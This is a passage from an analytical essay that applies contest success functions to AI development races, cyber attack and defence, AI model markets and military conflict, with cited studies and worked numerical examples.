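| 0.0375 | 1.6 to 1 | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| 0.075 | 2.5 to 1 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 0.15 | 6 to 1 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These figures describe a scenario in which labs are assumed to spend half their compute on research, and Gan chose a k of 0.075 so that the model would produce that spending. The spending determines only the product of k and the prize's share of the industry's value, and Gan assumes that share is one half. If it were a quarter, k would have to be 0.15 to explain the same spending, and a one-year lead would give odds of 6 to 1.

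Publishing research would even the odds by removing the lead, not by making the race more random. Gan points out that if every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each of three labs would have a one in three chance of winning whatever the value of k. If publishing with a three-month delay left a lab with a three-month lead, its odds of beating a rival would be 1.25 to 1.

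### Other rules for winning a race

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses the difference form to set shares of a prize instead of probabilities of winning. Two firms advance a dangerous technology until each decides to stop, and the curve divides the prize between them. A steeper curve raises the upper limit on how far they go. With the parameters of one of the paper's charts, that limit is 1.0 units of technology when the steepness k is 0, 3.5 when k is 1 and 4.7 when k is 2. As k increases, the lower limit rises and then falls, because a firm far ahead on a steep curve already has almost the whole prize and gains little by continuing.

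*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states choosing when to deploy a risky technology. The state that deploys the more capable version gets the first chance to win, and its rival gets a chance only if that attempt fails without causing a disaster. The contest is therefore more decisive when the first attempt is more reliable. In one of the paper's settings, the leader succeeds 80% of the time, causes a disaster 15% of the time and fails harmlessly the other 5%. The laggard would succeed 35% of the time but rarely gets to try, so the leader's odds of winning that round are 46 to 1. If the leader succeeded 55% of the time and failed harmlessly 30% of the time, its odds would be only 5 to 1.

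Simpler models fix the steepness in advance. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) divides the market in proportion to development speed, which is the ratio form with m = 1. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two otherwise identical countries whose chances of being first depend on whether each one accelerates, so it cannot show what an existing lead is worth.

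Some experiments model an AI race as a contest in which the company with the most progress wins outright. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which tests language models as players, a company advances by 1 unit per round if it works safely and by 1.5 if it doesn't. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. The random ending adds little luck for a company with a steady lead, since a single extra unsafe round is enough to win. But unsafe work also increases the chance that the company loses all its earnings. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a related experiment with people, players who were behind chose unsafe work more often. This suggests the input to an AI race can depend on the score, as effort does in basketball.

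A lab's budget is also an imperfect measure of its input. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, so a richer firm may be slower if it spends more on safety.

Rivals can be wrong about who is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the US Air Force estimated in 1957 that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and could have hundreds by 1959. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4.

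### Cyber conflict: when one success is enough

An attacker who wants to enter a network needs to succeed only once, but the defender has to stop every attempt. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the attacker gets in with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success when the two sides are equally capable, and its odds follow the ratio form with m = 1. The table gives the attacker's chance of getting in at least once.

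| Attempts | Equal capability | Attacker twice as capable | Defender twice as capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 5% |
| 69 | 50% | 75% | 29% |
| 300 | 95% | 99.8% | 78% |

More attempts make the attacker much more likely to win, but they do not make the contest much more decisive. With m = 1, 69 attempts and equal capability, the odds are even, and doubling the attacker's capability raises them to 3 to 1. The same doubling would raise even odds in a single contest to 2 to 1. The effective exponent at even odds never exceeds 1.39 times m, however many attempts the attacker makes. In a best-of-69 series it would be about 6.6 times m, because luck in one round can offset luck in another, whereas one lucky attempt is enough for a break-in to succeed.

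A defender with ten times as many points to protect needs about 10^(1/m) times the capability to keep the same chance of holding them all, where m measures how strongly capability affects each attempt. That is ten times the capability if m is 1, but only 2.2 times if m is 3.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, which may be far from true. Suppose 100 servers run the same software, and the only danger is a 1% chance that the attacker knows a flaw in it. The attacker gets into at least one server 1% of the time, while the formula would give 63%. But an attacker who knows the flaw can enter all 100, which would almost never happen if the servers failed independently. Shared software therefore helps the defender if a single breach is enough to lose, but helps the attacker if winning means disabling the whole network.

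The attacker may also have to complete a long sequence of steps without a mistake. If an intrusion takes ten steps and each has a 10% chance of alerting the defender, it succeeds 35% of the time. Five independent intrusions would succeed at least once 88% of the time. If the defender can shut the attacker out after the first alert, the chance stays at 35%. The attacker therefore benefits when attempts are anonymous and take few resources, and AI could reduce the resources needed.

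Better AI could also make each step more reliable, but perhaps slowly. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, under a standard scaling law for language models, halving the error rate takes about 90 times the training compute. If intrusion steps followed this law, 90 times the compute would cut the risk per step from 10% to 5% and raise the chance of completing all ten from 35% to 60%. This gives an m of only 0.23 for training compute. The law describes how well models predict text, so applying it to hacking is an assumption.

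### When attackers and defenders both search harder

Attackers and defenders can both use AI to look for flaws in the same software. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and each side has the same chance of finding any one of them, independently of the other. The defender patches every flaw it finds, and the attacker needs to find one that the defender missed.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Attacker's chance of having a usable flaw |
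|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |

The two sides are equally capable in every row. More searching helps the attacker at first, because the defender still misses most of what the attacker finds. Once both find more than half the flaws, further searching helps the defender. The ratio and difference forms can't describe this shift with a fixed advantage for one side, because each gives the same odds whenever the inputs are equal, however large they are.

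The defender's recovery depends on fast patching. If only half the patches are in place when the attack comes, the attacker's chance in the last row rises from 18% to almost 100%. New code can also add flaws as quickly as the defender removes them. But if both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, so a defender who searches first can patch many of the flaws the attacker would find, or in the extreme case all of them.

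A lead in cyberweapons may be hard to keep. Stafford and colleagues note that anyone who steals a cyberweapon's code has the weapon, whereas someone who steals the design of a physical weapon still needs materials and factories to build it.

### Markets: many small choices

In a market, a contest success function usually gives a share of customers. The inputs are quality and price, and the randomness comes mostly from differences between buyers. A simple version for two models is

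odds = 10^(quality lead / 400) × (rival's price / own price)^h

where the quality lead is in Elo points and h measures how strongly buyers respond to price.

Arena's votes measure only the first part, because visitors pay nothing. In late November 2026, the leading model on the text board was 26 points ahead of the tenth, which gave it 53.7% of the vote between the two. If paying customers judged quality in the same way, the tenth model could attract just as many customers by charging 14% less if h were 1, or 5% less if h were 3. On the web-development board, where the lead was 77 points, the discounts would be 36% for an h of 1 and 14% for an h of 3.

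These values of h are illustrations. Measuring h requires price changes unrelated to demand or quality. For example, a company could offer randomly chosen customers different prices for the same model and record what they choose. Comparing sales before and after a launch won't work, because a new model often changes price and quality together.

A model with a 53.7% chance of winning each buyer will almost certainly lead a market of thousands of independent buyers, as it would a large blind trial, but it will get only about 53.7% of the customers.

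Automatic testing could make market shares less equal. Software that compares two models on thousands of a company's own tasks could detect a small difference in quality that one employee would miss, then send every task to the better model. But if the models are good at different tasks, the software will divide the work between them.

Fogelson and colleagues distinguish measures that have an upper limit from those that don't, and the same distinction applies to buyers. As models approach perfect accuracy on short tasks, an engineer who checks a coding agent's work every few hours has less and less reason to pay for the best agent, but an engineer who wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible can still gain from every improvement.

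Customers who rarely switch make a market look noisier than it is. Suppose two companies each have half the customers, and one releases a new model that 72% of customers would choose if they compared the two companies' products. If a random fifth of customers reconsider each month, that company has 54% of the market after one month and 70% after ten. An analyst who looked only at the first month would greatly underestimate the effect of quality. Slow switching also gives a company that enters early more time to build a large share before a better product appears.

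### War: from better AI to winning battles

AI can affect a battle only through things like aim, speed, coordination and supply. Estimating its effect on the odds therefore requires estimating how much combat power it adds, and then how much that power improves the chance of winning. Hwang's estimate of m for the Second World War, 3.42, applies only to the second step.

Suppose one army's AI is twice as capable as its opponent's by some measure. If combat power grew with the square root of that measure, the army would have 1.41 times the power and a 77% chance of winning. If combat power grew only with the tenth root, the chance would be 56%. We can't learn which is closer from records of past battles, because the armies in them did not use AI, but we could learn it from trials in which otherwise equal units fight with different AI systems.

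Stafford and colleagues list several reasons a better weapon may not bring victory: a flaw in its design, an effective defence, a poor plan for using it, and leaders who misjudge the enemy's resolve. Some of these problems would affect a whole army at once. If 1,000 drones run the same software and there is a 10% chance that the enemy can disable it, doubling the number of drones does not reduce that risk.

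AI could also change how forces meet. Suppose a defender spreads 1,000 soldiers evenly over ten river crossings, and an attacker sends 300 to one of them. The attacker is outnumbered by more than 3 to 1 overall but has a 3 to 1 advantage at the crossing. With m = 1 and no other advantage on either side, the attacker wins there 75% of the time. If AI improves surveillance enough for half of the other defenders to arrive in time, the attacker faces 550 soldiers and wins only 35% of the time. AI that helps the attacker hide or move faster would raise the attacker's chances. Weapons that coordinate their fire could also bring a battle closer to Lanchester's square law, where a lead in numbers counts for more.

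Growing both sides' forces in proportion can favour the attacker. Suppose a defender sends one interceptor against each incoming missile, each interceptor works 90% of the time, and a single missile that gets through destroys the target. The attacker succeeds 41% of the time with five missiles against five interceptors, and 99.5% of the time with 50 against 50.

The defender can restore the balance by sending two interceptors at each missile. If they work independently, only 1% of missiles get through, and an attack with 50 missiles succeeds 39% of the time. Against 500 missiles, the defender would need three interceptors per missile for the same odds. The defender's costs therefore grow faster than the attacker's, unless its interceptors become more accurate or cheaper. If the target could survive 20 hits, the 50-missile attack would almost certainly fail even with one interceptor per missile,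 because only five missiles would get through on average.
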